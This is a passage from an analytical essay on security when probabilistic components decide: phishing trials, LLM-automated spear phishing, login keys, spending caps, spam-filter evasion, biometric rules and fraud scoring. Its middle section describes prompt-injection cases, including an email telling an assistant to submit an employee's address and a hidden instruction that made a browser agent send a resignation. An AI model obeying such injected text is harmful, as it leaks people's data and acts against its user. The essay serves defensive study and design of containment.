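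Warnings on the emails themselves had a much larger effect, cutting clicks from about 10% to between 3% and 4%. A short warning worked about as well as a detailed one. However, the company put these warnings only on its test emails, so employees could learn that any email with a warning was fake. In normal use, a filter would add the warnings, marking some legitimate emails and missing some malicious ones.

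### Emails written by AI

Attackers once had to choose between sending one generic email to thousands of people and spending time on a personal email to each. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested whether language models remove this choice. They targeted all 7,741 employees of a German university. For each of 3,310 people, a program searched the web for the person's email address, and language models condensed the results into a profile, picked a plausible sender and wrote a matching email, such as a conference invitation. This cost about three cents per person.

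Of those 3,310 people, 10.0% clicked. Generic emails had a click rate of about 4%, whether a person or a model had written them. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 personalized emails got a click rate of 24%, though the small sample leaves a wide margin of error. At a click rate of 10%, seven emails cost the attacker about 20 cents and give even odds of at least one click.

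The researchers regard 10% as a lower bound, because they used models small enough to run on a single graphics card and the university had told its staff a week earlier to expect a phishing exercise. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) used stronger commercial models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. 54% of recipients clicked on the AI-written emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. But the trial had only 101 participants in four groups. They had volunteered to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they had more reason than most employees to open a message from a stranger. The comparison between the groups is therefore more informative than the 54% figure.

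In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people read AI-written phishing emails and chose what they would do. They said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses, and they found the most personalised emails the most convincing. These answers measure intentions, which may differ from what people do when they have a full inbox.

### What a click does and does not show

Clicking on a phishing email does not always lead to a breach. In the university records that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees clicked on 12.5% of the test emails, but in the campaigns that asked for a login they submitted one only 3.0% of the time. Lain and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with dangerous actions following 73% of clicks. That figure is too high because the company could not detect when people opened an attachment without enabling macros, so it left them out of the click count. The company also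 did not check the passwords people entered, so some may have been fake. A real password may still not be enough for an attacker if the real site asks for a second proof of identity.

The test emails in the San Diego and German trials also bypassed the spam filter. The trials' click rates therefore apply to emails that reach an inbox, not to all the emails attackers send.

Other features of the trials make staff look harder to deceive than they are. Employees generally knew that their employer ran such tests, and most emails were not tailored to the recipient. Lain's partner company had planned a ninth email that imitated fraud in the name of the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused too much confusion. The trials also tested links and attachments, not requests for money, so nobody can use their click rates to estimate how often a clerk would approve a false refund. The trials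 do show that an attacker who keeps trying will deceive someone, and how much harm follows depends on the containment.

### Login keys that do not need vigilance

Engineers have a remedy for stolen passwords that works however convincing the phishing email is. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the login rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under these rules, a login method is phishing-resistant if it keeps login secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in.

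A six-digit code from a phone does not qualify. A fake site can collect the password and the code and pass both to the real site, which then lets the attacker in. The code proves the employee has the phone, but it isn't tied to the site the employee is looking at.

WebAuthn, a standard for login keys, adds this tie. When an employee registers a key with a site, the key creates a secret for that site's domain name. At each later login, the site sends a new random challenge, and the browser passes the key the domain name of the connected site. The key signs the challenge with the secret for that domain. A fake site has a different domain, so even if the employee believes the email, the key has no secret for that site and produces nothing the attacker could use on the real one.

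This guarantee holds for every input, like the bound on the Miller–Rabin test, and it comes from the protocol's design, not from a trial with users. It still depends on the key, the browser and the system that certifies domain names, which all become part of the trusted computing base. NIST requires phishing-resistant login at the highest of its three assurance levels and requires systems at the middle level to offer it. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations would probably benefit more from hardware keys, or from password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, than from training.

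A login key protects only the login. An attacker can still phone the help desk, pretend to have lost the key and ask for a new one, and a clerk who has logged in properly can still believe a customer's lie.

### Approval, logs and punishment

Employers use other controls to limit what a deceived or dishonest employee can do. Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree to a payment before it goes out. Separation of duties prevents any one person from carrying out every step of a transaction, so the employee who enters a supplier's bank details cannot also pay the supplier. None of the phishing trials measured either practice. The case for them rests on long custom and on the reasoning that, if errors are independent, two people are less likely to both make a mistake than one person is alone.

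A second approval protects less against a more convincing lie. Two San Diego employees who each received the vacation notice would both have clicked about 9% of the time, even if they decided independently. If the second approver simply trusts the first, the second approval adds nothing. It helps more when the second approver checks something the attacker doesn't control, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

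Logs record who did what and when. They let someone find a false refund, and perhaps reverse it, before many more occur, but they do not prevent it. An employer cannot rely on deceived employees to report the deception. In the study by Lain and colleagues, only 6% of those who took a dangerous action and saw no training page telling them so immediately reported the email.

Reports from their colleagues were more useful. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one would probably do so within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, staff reports pointed to 252 large campaigns by real attackers. The formula for retries favours the defender here because a single report is enough to start a response, although a single mistake may still let the attacker in.

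Employers can also dismiss staff who steal, or have them prosecuted, but this threat is aimed mainly at dishonesty. A deceived clerk thinks the refund is legitimate, so fear of punishment can at most make the clerk more careful. There is a little evidence that it does. In a 2024 study that Ho and colleagues describe, emails warning of consequences for failing future tests worked as well as training, which had only a small effect. The San Diego trial did not test fear of punishment, because the organisation had assured its staff that their results would not affect their jobs.

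*Phishing your staff*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that punishment can also backfire, because fear of it can stop people from reporting incidents. An employer that punishes every mistake may lose the early reports that make a large workforce useful. These studies did not measure the effect of actual dismissals or prosecutions, so the use of these penalties to protect against deception is also based on custom.

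### A refund desk with a loss ceiling

Suppose a shop lets a clerk refund up to €50 per case and €1,000 per day. The payment program enforces both limits, and the clerk cannot change them. If the clerk wrongly approves $F$ refunds in a day, the shop loses at most

$$\min(€50 \times F,\ €1{,}000)$$

Suppose thieves submit 100 false claims of €50 in one day, and no one submits an honest claim. The table shows how the loss depends on the share of claims the clerk believes.

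| Share of false claims that deceive the clerk | Loss without the daily limit | Loss with the daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €250 | €250 |
| 20% | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 50% | €2,500 | €1,000 |
| 100% | €5,000 | €1,000 |

The shop can lose at most €1,000 a day, however often the clerk is deceived. It therefore does not need to know how gullible the clerk is, which no trial could measure for lies that nobody has invented yet. The payment program acts as a reference monitor, so for money the desk satisfies the middle version of the claim, even though a fallible person makes every decision below the limits.

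The €1,000 ceiling is per day, so thieves could still take €30,000 in a month if nobody read the logs. It also applies to each clerk separately, unless the shop sets a limit for the whole desk. The ceiling can also cause false rejects, because if thieves use up the €1,000 by noon, honest customers have to wait until the next day for their refunds.

The limits don't protect the customer data that the clerk can read. To handle a refund, the clerk may need to see a customer's name, home address and past orders. A caller who pretends to be the customer might get the clerk to read out the address, and if the caller is a violent former partner, that mistake could do far more harm than the loss of €1,000. The shop can sometimes cancel a wrongful refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address. If the clerk can also change the email address on an account, a thief may be able to take over the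 account and whatever is stored in it.

The shop can reduce this risk by showing the clerk only the record of the customer whose case is open, and by hiding the parts not needed for a refund. It can also limit how many records a clerk opens per day, which caps the number of people affected but not the harm to each. Only the clerk's judgement prevents a caller from getting an address that remains visible. An ordinary customer service desk is therefore insecure by the middle version, and companies accept this.

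### Giving an AI agent the clerk's controls

In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu use a similar refund desk to argue that developers should treat an AI agent like a member of staff. They observe that prompt injections increasingly resemble the lies people tell each other. In one example from 2025, an email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. It asked the reader's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system, and claimed the assistant had full authorisation to do so. In a test with one specific user request, the attack worked half the time.

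Shadwell and Spânu say that filters usually miss such messages, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. They conclude that developers should also limit what a successful lie can achieve. A company expects some customers to mislead its clerks, so it has deterministic systems that cap refunds. Shadwell and Spânu recommend placing the same controls on the agent as should be placed on a human in its position.

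This argument is sound for money. The €1,000 ceiling holds whether the clerk is a person or a language model, because it does not depend on why the clerk made a mistake. The same is true of separation of duties, as long as a program enforces it.

OpenAI's Safe Url tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and then either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. In the second case the user makes the final decision, and the phishing trials give little reason to think that people reliably notice when something is wrong.

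### Where agents differ from staff

Controls designed for people often depend on unstated facts about them, such as the differences between employees. The most successful San Diego email still failed with 69% of its recipients. If a shop replaces 100 clerks with 100 copies of one model with the same instructions, a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive most of the others. If each copy can pay out up to €1,000 a day, a single message could cost the shop €100,000 in a day. A thief would have to deceive all 100 human clerks to steal that much, and some would probably report the attempt. The shop therefore needs a limit on the copies' combined payouts.

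Uniformity also helps the defender, because a developer can update every copy of an agent at once, while an employer cannot correct 19,789 people this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack on the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office message. According to OpenAI, the agent caught this attack after an update.

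Attackers can practise on a model more easily than on a person, because every failed attempt on a person risks a report. OpenAI found the resignation attack using a language model it had trained as an automated attacker. This attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. An outsider would not see the agent's full reasoning, but could buy access to the same product and practise on their own account, where the shop cannot count the failures or block the sender.

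An agent can also work much faster than a clerk. A clerk who opens one customer record a minute sees 480 in an eight-hour day, while an agent with the same access might copy the whole database before anyone looks at the log. The clerk's slowness limits access, although no one designed it to, and a developer who replaces the clerk with an agent has to write that limit into the program. The daily refund limit still holds for an agent, but the thieves may reach it within seconds, so a person watching for unusual refunds would have no time to step in.

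Finally, a company can switch off or replace an agent, but that prospect does not deter the agent as dismissal or prison deters an employee. This difference matters more for deliberate misuse, where employers rely on staff having something to lose, than for deception, where clerks do not know they are doing anything wrong. Whether a thief deceives an employee or an agent, the police can still pursue the thief if they can find them.

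The Decoder rejects the comparison with people altogether. It was responding to an earlier statement about Atlas, in which OpenAI likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder argues that people can learn to resist scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas only the developer can fix the technical flaw in the model that prompt injection exploits. In its view, the comparison shifts responsibility from OpenAI to its users.

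The trials weaken the argument about learning. Training lowered the click rate by 1.7 points in San Diego and may have raised it at Lain's partner company. Employers have not eliminated human gullibility, just as developers have not eliminated prompt injection, so employers limit the damage instead. *AI Goes Phishing*, published by Czybik's institute, BIFOLD, draws the same lesson from the German trial and urges organisations to assume that attackers will eventually take over some accounts. Containment can work even if the two weaknesses have different causes, as long as the limits hold when the operator, human or not, is wrong.

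The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. An employer chooses its clerks, sets their limits and usually pays for their mistakes. The user of a browser agent may have no say in its limits. OpenAI nevertheless advises users to check confirmation requests carefully, and a user who approves the wrong one may bear the loss. The Decoder also doubts that agents should handle banking or confidential documents while the flaw remains. A spending limit addresses much of that concern for payments, but it doesn't protect documents. Companies let people read confidential files partly because people are slow, differ from one another and fear losing their jobs. An agent at the refund desk should therefore have access to less customer data than the clerk it replaces.

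## Spam filters and biometric login

Spam filters and fingerprint readers made probabilistic security decisions long before language models had access to email. A spam filter scores how much an email resembles spam, a fingerprint reader scores how closely a finger matches the one on record, and both compare the score with a threshold. Errors by a fingerprint reader can be more serious, because they may give the wrong person access to someone's bank account, while a spam filter's errors put email in the wrong folder.

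### From a score to a decision

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described a filter that counted how often each word appeared in examples of junk and legitimate mail. It used these counts and the words in a new message to estimate the probability that the message was junk. If the estimate exceeded 99.9%, the filter put the message in the junk folder.

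The threshold was so high because people mind losing a real email much more than seeing an advertisement. Let $p$ be the probability that a message is junk, $c_A$ the cost of a false accept (junk in the inbox) and $c_R$ the cost of a false reject (a legitimate message in the junk folder). Delivering the message has an expected cost of $p\,c_A$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_R$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

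$$p > \frac{c_R}{c_R + c_A}$$

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. A threshold of 99.9% makes sense if losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as receiving a piece of junk. Lowering the threshold catches more junk but loses more legitimate mail, and raising it does the reverse. Engineers can reduce both errors at once only by improving the scores.

Sahami and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by giving the filter more evidence. Using words alone, it missed 10 of 175 junk messages and wrongly blocked 5 of 76 legitimate ones, going by the percentages they report. They then added about 35 phrases, such as "FREE!", and about 20 other clues, such as whether the sender had an .edu address, which junk mailers almost never had. With the threshold unchanged, the filter missed 3 junk messages and blocked no legitimate ones. But the test was small. A filter that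 blocks almost 4% of legitimate mail would still have a one-in-twenty chance of blocking none of 76 messages.

The filter also blocked more legitimate mail than its 99.9% threshold implied. When it used words alone, about 3% of the messages it blocked were legitimate, whereas accurate estimates would have kept that share to at most one in a thousand. The filter treated each word as independent evidence, so words that tend to occur together made its estimates overconfident. Sahami and colleagues acknowledged that the probabilities were not very accurate and chose the threshold partly by looking at the values the filter produced.

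### How much spam gets through

The best recent figures come from *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), the June 2026 report from the testing organisation Virus Bulletin. Răileanu and Luca sent 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones through eleven products over 16 days in May. Nine of the products missed between 0.012% and 0.615% of the spam and blocked none of the legitimate emails, although one of the nine blocked 2 of 53 newsletters. About 11,000 of the spam emails linked to a phishing or malware site, and the same nine products missed between 0.01% and 0.48% of those. The open-source filter Rspamd did much worse, missing 32% of the spam and 45% of the emails with dangerous links, and blocking 39 legitimate emails.

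A filter that blocked none of 1,177 legitimate emails could still have a true error rate as high as 0.25%. At that rate, someone who gets 40 legitimate emails a day would lose one every ten days.

These rates also change with the mail that attackers send. Bitdefender's filter missed 0.003% of phishing emails in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (September 2025) and 0.06% in the May 2026 test. In the September 2026 report, Răileanu and Luca found that it missed 0.03%. The miss rate rose twentyfold between the first two tests, although the filter was near the top in all three.

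Figures for the largest mail services come from the providers themselves. In *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026), an interview with a Google vice-president, Gmail is reported to block more than 100 million phishing attempts a day. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and claims that it stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At that rate, Gmail blocks nearly 14.4 billion spam emails a day. If it stopped exactly 99.9%, about 14 million unwanted emails a day would still reach its users.

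Microsoft (2025) reported screening an average of 5 billion emails a day. It observed 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated fraud campaign that quarter that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours.

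Companies disagree about how many attacks the big providers miss. Microsoft (2026) reported that from February to April its Defender product missed 59% fewer serious threats than the best rival mail gateway in its comparison. Proofpoint, which sells a rival product, counted a median of 408 advanced threats per 1,000 users that had got past Microsoft's filter. Both companies have an interest in the result and can count only the misses they eventually recognise. Neither figure includes the number of attacks the filter faced, so neither is a miss rate.

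### How spammers adapt

Early filters such as Sahami's worked well at first because spammers were not yet writing emails to evade them. According to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), spammers soon learned to add harmless words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. When engineers taught the filters to recognise these tricks, spammers found new ones.

The arithmetic inside such a filter makes this fairly easy. It adds up points for each message, positive for words typical of junk and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The total is an estimate of

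$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A threshold of 99.9% corresponds to about 6.9 points. Suppose a spammer's email scores 9.0, and adding any of certain harmless words, such as "meeting", lowers the score by 0.8. Three such words bring it down to 6.6, and the email gets through. With a threshold of 50%, or zero points, the spammer would need twelve words. So a high threshold, which protects legitimate mail, also makes the filter easier to evade.

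Dalvi and colleagues treat this as a game. The spammer looks for the least burdensome changes that bring the message's score below the threshold, and makes them only if getting through is worth the burden. A spammer won't disguise an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. The filter's designer can work out the same changes in advance and build a filter that expects them. In experiments, filters built this way could do far better than ordinary ones. But Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's methods and what the other stood to gain or lose, and they expected that keeping filters up to date would always take some human work.

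In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek gave efficient methods for a spammer to learn enough about a filter that adds up points to evade it, and demonstrated them on real spam data. The methods don't assume that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic.

Attackers now often leave nothing suspicious in the email itself. Răileanu and Luca describe a German payment reminder from August 2026 that got past many filters. It had no attachment, and its link led to a page made mostly of decoy content. A hidden script collected details of the visitor's browser and time zone before the page redirected the visitor to a site that the researchers suspect was part of a cryptocurrency fraud. An automatic scanner that visited the page could easily have seen only the decoy.

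### What stands behind the filter

Mail providers supplement the filter with other safeguards, including sender authentication, which consists of three standards. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner specify what the receiving server should do with mail that fails. These are fixed rules, so persuasive wording does not help an attacker forge mail from a bank that uses all three strictly.

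However, authentication shows only which domain sent an email, and the sender may still be dishonest. In August 2026, criminals imitating a Romanian bank sent a properly signed email from the unrelated domain xmasbrick.com. In the spring, others put a phishing message into a support ticket on Atlassian's Jira service, and Atlassian's system sent it out with a valid signature. Another phishing email, with a fake purchase order, was probably sent from a hijacked Microsoft 365 account and passed all three checks.

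Providers can also open attachments in a sandbox, an isolated computer on which malicious software can do no damage, and watch what happens. Lists of known malicious files are not enough because, according to Google, 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. But a sandbox may find nothing if the attachment is harmless by itself, like the fake purchase order, which was a Word document that contained only a link to a phishing page.

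Users and providers can undo some of the filter's mistakes. *Gmail Emails Going to Spam or Trash* (O'Brien, 2026) explains that if Gmail wrongly files a message as spam, the user can search all folders for it and press "Not spam". This works only if the user notices that the message is missing. Providers can also remove malicious emails after delivery, once they recognise them. Microsoft reports that Defender accounted for 96% of such removals among customers who also used another company's add-on filter. This share doesn't measure how many malicious emails stayed in inboxes, or how many people clicked on them before removal. Proofpoint found that the threats it identified had already been in users' mailboxes for a median of 41.7 minutes.

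Adding another company's filter seems to help only a little. Microsoft found that add-ons improved detection of malicious email by an average of 0.13%. Microsoft benefits if customers think they don't need add-ons, but the gain would also be small if different filters tend to miss the same emails.

### Why a missed email is a limited failure

If attackers send someone 1,000 malicious emails and the spam filter misses five, those five can do harm, but without the filter all 1,000 would have arrived. A missed email therefore leaves the recipient no worse off than having no filter. The filter's mistake does not give the attacker a password or permission to spend money. Any damage depends on what the recipient does next and what their account can do.

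A spam filter reads everyone's private mail, but its output is only a score or a choice of folder. An attacker who fools the filter can get an email delivered, but cannot make it forward the user's password-reset messages, because the filter has no way to send data out, which is the third part of Willison's trifecta.

A spam filter usually does no harm, but there are two exceptions. It may make people less careful if they assume that anything in the inbox is safe. It can also block mail they need. If a job offer goes to the spam folder, the applicant may lose the job, and the employer may never learn why nobody replied. Filters therefore use a high threshold for marking mail as spam and put it in a folder where users can recover it.

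An AI agent with a payment tool is different because it acts on what it reads. If it pays a fake invoice, the user loses money that would have been safe without the agent. A spam filter in front of the agent reduces the number of fake invoices it reads, but if nothing else stops the payment, the filter becomes the security boundary, and the same miss rate matters much more. The good record of spam filters is evidence that probabilistic components can safely give advice, but it is little evidence that they can safely spend money.

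### NIST's conditions for biometric login

A biometric match can unlock an account. No two scans of a finger or face are identical, so the software has to accept an approximate match. Engineers call it a false match when the software accepts the wrong person and a false non-match when it rejects the right one. Designers usually choose a threshold that makes false matches rare, because a wrongly rejected user can try again or log in another way. For spam filters, they make the opposite choice and let doubtful mail through.

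In the NIST login rules of July 2025, Temoshok and colleagues support only "limited use of biometrics for authentication". One of their reasons is that biometric comparison is probabilistic, whereas passwords, keys and other factors are deterministic. A password is either right or wrong, and the right one works every time. They also point out that biometric features are not secret, because anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on things they touch. Users can change a stolen password, but the technology for revoking a stolen fingerprint is not widely available.

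NIST nevertheless permits biometric login under several conditions. One is that the system must combine the biometric with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a cryptographic secret. The physical authenticator matters most against remote attackers. If a website accepted a face alone, with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker could try one face once on each of 10,000 accounts and have a 63% chance of getting into at least one. Limiting the number of tries per account would not prevent this, but requiring the attacker to also have each victim's phone would.

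NIST now requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. It previously accepted 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The new rate must hold for every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect accuracy. Since the system must use one fixed threshold for everyone, that threshold must be strict enough for the group with the highest false match rate. NIST also recommends, but does not require, a false non-match rate below 5%.

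The system must limit failed attempts as well. After five failures in a row, or ten if it has adequate spoof detection, it must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 50 failures in a row, or 100 with spoof detection, it must switch off biometric login and offer another factor if the user has already set one up. These limits should rarely affect the owner. If each attempt fails independently 5% of the time, five failures in a row happen about three times in ten million. But a cut on the finger can make every attempt fail, so the real figure is higher.

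Users must always have a non-biometric way to log in. This helps people whose fingerprints the reader cannot recognise, but it also lets a thief who has watched the owner type a PIN log in without faking a fingerprint.

Spoof detection is meant to distinguish a live person from a photograph, mask or artificial finger. NIST requires it for face login, recommends it for fingerprints and irises, and bans voice login. NIST also recommends, but does not require, testing to show that the system accepts fewer than 7% of attempts with a fake.

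NIST prefers systems that compare the biometric on the user's own device, because a central system exposes more people to a single attack. With face recognition, the user must do something deliberate, such as tapping a button, since a phone's camera may capture the owner's face when they are not trying to log in.

### Random strangers and deliberate fakes

NIST's figure of 1 in 10,000 describes a "zero-effort" impostor, meaning someone who presents their own finger or face and hopes to match. The 7% figure describes someone who brings a fake. The formula for retries gives the chance of getting in with each method, if the tries are independent:

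| Method | Chance per try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's own finger or face | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| A fake, at NIST's recommended limit | 7% | 52% | 99.9% |

One hundred tries by random strangers have about a 1% chance of success, whereas ten tries with a fake have about a 52% chance. Per try, a fake is 700 times as likely to work as a random stranger, and the same reader could have both rates. A buyer who saw only the false match rate would think the limit on attempts made a break-in very unlikely, but a thief with a fake might get in before the first delay began.

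The delays add little protection if the thief has the phone. A thief who uses up the first ten attempts can make the other 90 in about 45 minutes. Reporting the theft within that time may stop the thief, because NIST requires providers to disable a lost or stolen device as soon as the owner reports it, but the owner may be asleep and unable to report it in time.

The independence assumption matters here too. Suppose 7% of fakes always work and the rest never do. An attacker who tried the same fake ten times would then get in only 7% of the time, while one who tried ten different fakes would get in 52% of the time. Real attacks probably fall in between.

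NIST's conditions therefore protect well against remote attackers, who can't use a guessed fingerprint without the secret in the phone. Against a thief who already has the phone, the biometric check is the only remaining safeguard, so a probabilistic component serves as the security boundary. This fails the middle version of the claim but satisfies the weak one, because the design never relies on biometrics alone. The conditions also limit how often a thief can try but set no ceiling on how much a successful thief can take, which depends on the account.

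### BIO-key's objection

BIO-key, which sells fingerprint systems, objected to NIST's reasoning in comments on an earlier draft, apparently the one Temoshok and colleagues released in December 2022. It wanted NIST to accept a fingerprint matched on a central server as a login factor without a phone or key. It called the distinction between probabilistic and deterministic factors misleading, because a login compares the finger with only one person's record, and modern fingerprint software makes fewer than one false match in hundreds of thousands of comparisons. BIO-key also blamed the requirement for a phone or key on the influence of companies that sell login hardware. It has its own commercial interest, since the requirement makes central fingerprint matching harder to sell.

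BIO-key is right that calling a login method "probabilistic" reveals very little about its security. An attacker can also guess a six-digit login code, with a chance of about 1 in 10,000 under NIST's general limit of 100 failed attempts. If a fingerprint reader makes one false match in 500,000 comparisons, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 random strangers is about 1 in 5,000. Against random guesses, then, a very good fingerprint reader is nearly as secure as a six-digit code.

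A lower false match rate doesn't show that a reader is better at rejecting fakes. A reader that is fifty times as accurate with random strangers may still accept 7% of artificial fingers, and a thief with one would then have a 52% chance of getting in within ten tries. NIST notes separately that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation, which is a much stronger reason than the one about probability. An attacker can greatly improve the odds of fooling a fingerprint reader by copying a print the owner left on a glass. Learning about the owner doesn't improve the odds of guessing a random code, although a phishing site can steal one.

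BIO-key replies that biometrics depend on integrity rather than secrecy, because the system must be sure that it is measuring a real finger and that nobody has altered the data on the way. This is a fair description of how biometrics should work, but it makes the sensor part of the trusted computing base. When people log in from their own devices, an attacker may be able to bypass the sensor by feeding a stored image directly into the software. NIST allows central matching if the system authenticates the sensor or device and protects the connection, but it still requires the user to have a physical authenticator as well.

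BIO-key's best argument is that central matching makes it harder for users to share logins deliberately, because the employer controls whose fingerprints are on record. Without it, an employee can lend a colleague a security key, or register the colleague's finger on their own phone, and the employer will not know who has logged in. NIST's rules are not meant to prevent deliberate sharing, and Temoshok and colleagues concede that few technical controls can. A hospital that needs to know which nurse opened a patient's record therefore has a good reason to match fingerprints centrally, using readers attached to its own computers. A bank whose customers log in from home doesn't control the readers, so it has a greater need for the secret in the customer's phone.

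## Payment records and fraud models

After a customer logs in or enters a card number on a shop's website, the bank still has to decide whether to make the payment. A model estimates in real time how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, and it is sometimes wrong. Accepting a fraudulent payment can send money to a thief, which is worse than letting a spam email through, so payments are a harder test of whether probabilistic components can be trusted. The results are also public, because European banks have to report their fraud to regulators.

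### Scoring a payment

Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a set of EU technical rules on payment security, requires a bank to give a payment a risk score before skipping an identity check (Article 18, *Transaction risk analysis*). The bank chooses the formula, but the score must reflect at least the customer's past spending, the payment histories of the bank's customers, any departure from the customer's usual pattern and, where the bank supplied the device or software, the locations of payer and payee.

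A simple formula multiplies the overall odds of fraud by a factor for each suspicious sign. In 2024, about 680 in every million European card payments made remotely, mostly over the internet, were fraudulent, which gives overall odds of about 0.00068. Suppose a new device is ten times as common among fraudulent payments as among genuine ones, an unusually large amount is eight times as common, and an unfamiliar country is five times as common. If the signs are independent, a payment with all three has odds 400 times higher, or about 0.27, which is a 21% chance of fraud.

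The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask for more proof of identity. Suppose the payment is €200 and the bank loses all of it if it approves a fraud. Refusing a genuine customer costs the bank €20 in lost business. An extra identity check costs 50 cents, because some customers give up, and it stops 90% of frauds. If the chance of fraud is $p$, the expected costs in euros are:

$$\text{approve: } 200p \qquad \text{check: } 0.5 + 20p \qquad \text{refuse: } 20(1-p)$$

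Approving is cheapest when $p$ is below about 0.28%, refusing is cheapest above about 49%, and the extra check is cheapest in between.

| Suspicious signs | Chance of fraud | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | Approve |
| New device | 0.7% | Extra check |
| New device, large amount | 5% | Extra check |
| New device, large amount, unfamiliar country | 21% | Extra check |
| All of these, and a payee 20 times as common in frauds | 84% | Refuse |

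The table leaves out the slight drop in the odds when a sign is absent. If the bank could only approve or refuse, it would refuse any payment with more than a 9% chance of fraud. That would include the payment with a 21% chance, although about four in five such payments are genuine.

In Europe the extra check is usually strong customer authentication (SCA), which requires two different kinds of proof from the customer, such as a password and a phone, or a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, the resulting code works only for the amount and payee the customer specified, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it to pay someone else. The login keys that work only on the correct website are restricted in a similar way.

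Most of these signs help a bank notice a stranger using someone's account. They are less useful when a thief persuades the customer to make the payment, because the device, location and fingerprint are all correct. The same would be true if someone used an email to deceive an AI assistant that was already logged in as the user. The bank's model might still flag an odd amount or an unfamiliar payee, but people often pay someone for the first time.

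### Why most alerts are false

Because fraud is rare, even an accurate model raises mostly false alarms. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The base rate is the share of events that are real attacks.

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives a base rate for card payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). In 2024, about 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments were fraudulent, or roughly 150 per million. Some of the report's totals leave out a country with incomplete data.

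Suppose a model catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it catches 135 of the 150 frauds. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,850 genuine payments. The bank therefore gets about 1,135 alerts, of which 135, or 12%, are real. In general, if $r$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of frauds that the model catches and $f$ the share of genuine payments that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

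$$\frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}$$

Catching more frauds barely raises the share of alerts that are real. A model that caught all 150 would still produce about 1,000 false alarms, so the share would be only 13%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the original model flagged 0.01% of genuine payments instead of 0.1%, the share would rise to 57%.

The same model also performs very differently on different kinds of payment:

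| Kind of payment | Frauds per million | Real alerts per million | False alerts per million | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit transfer | 20 | 18 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Card, in person | 30 | 27 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Card, all payments | 150 | 135 | 1,000 | 12% |
| Card, remote | 680 | 612 | 999 | 38% |

These shares are probably somewhat lower than the true base rate of fraud among attempted payments. The EBA and ECB count only frauds that went through, which leaves out those that banks' existing models had already stopped.

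Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on how the bank responds to alerts. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, so stopping 135 of them saves about €10,300, or €9 per alert. This easily justifies asking 1,135 customers to confirm a payment on their phones, but it might not pay for an employee to call each of them. Refusing all the flagged payments would be worse, because the average card payment was €36 and the bank would turn away about €36,000 of genuine purchases to prevent €10,300 of fraud. Axelsson's argument is therefore a strong objection to using a model to refuse payments automatically, but a much weaker one to using it to select which customers to ask for more proof.

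### When a score may replace an identity check

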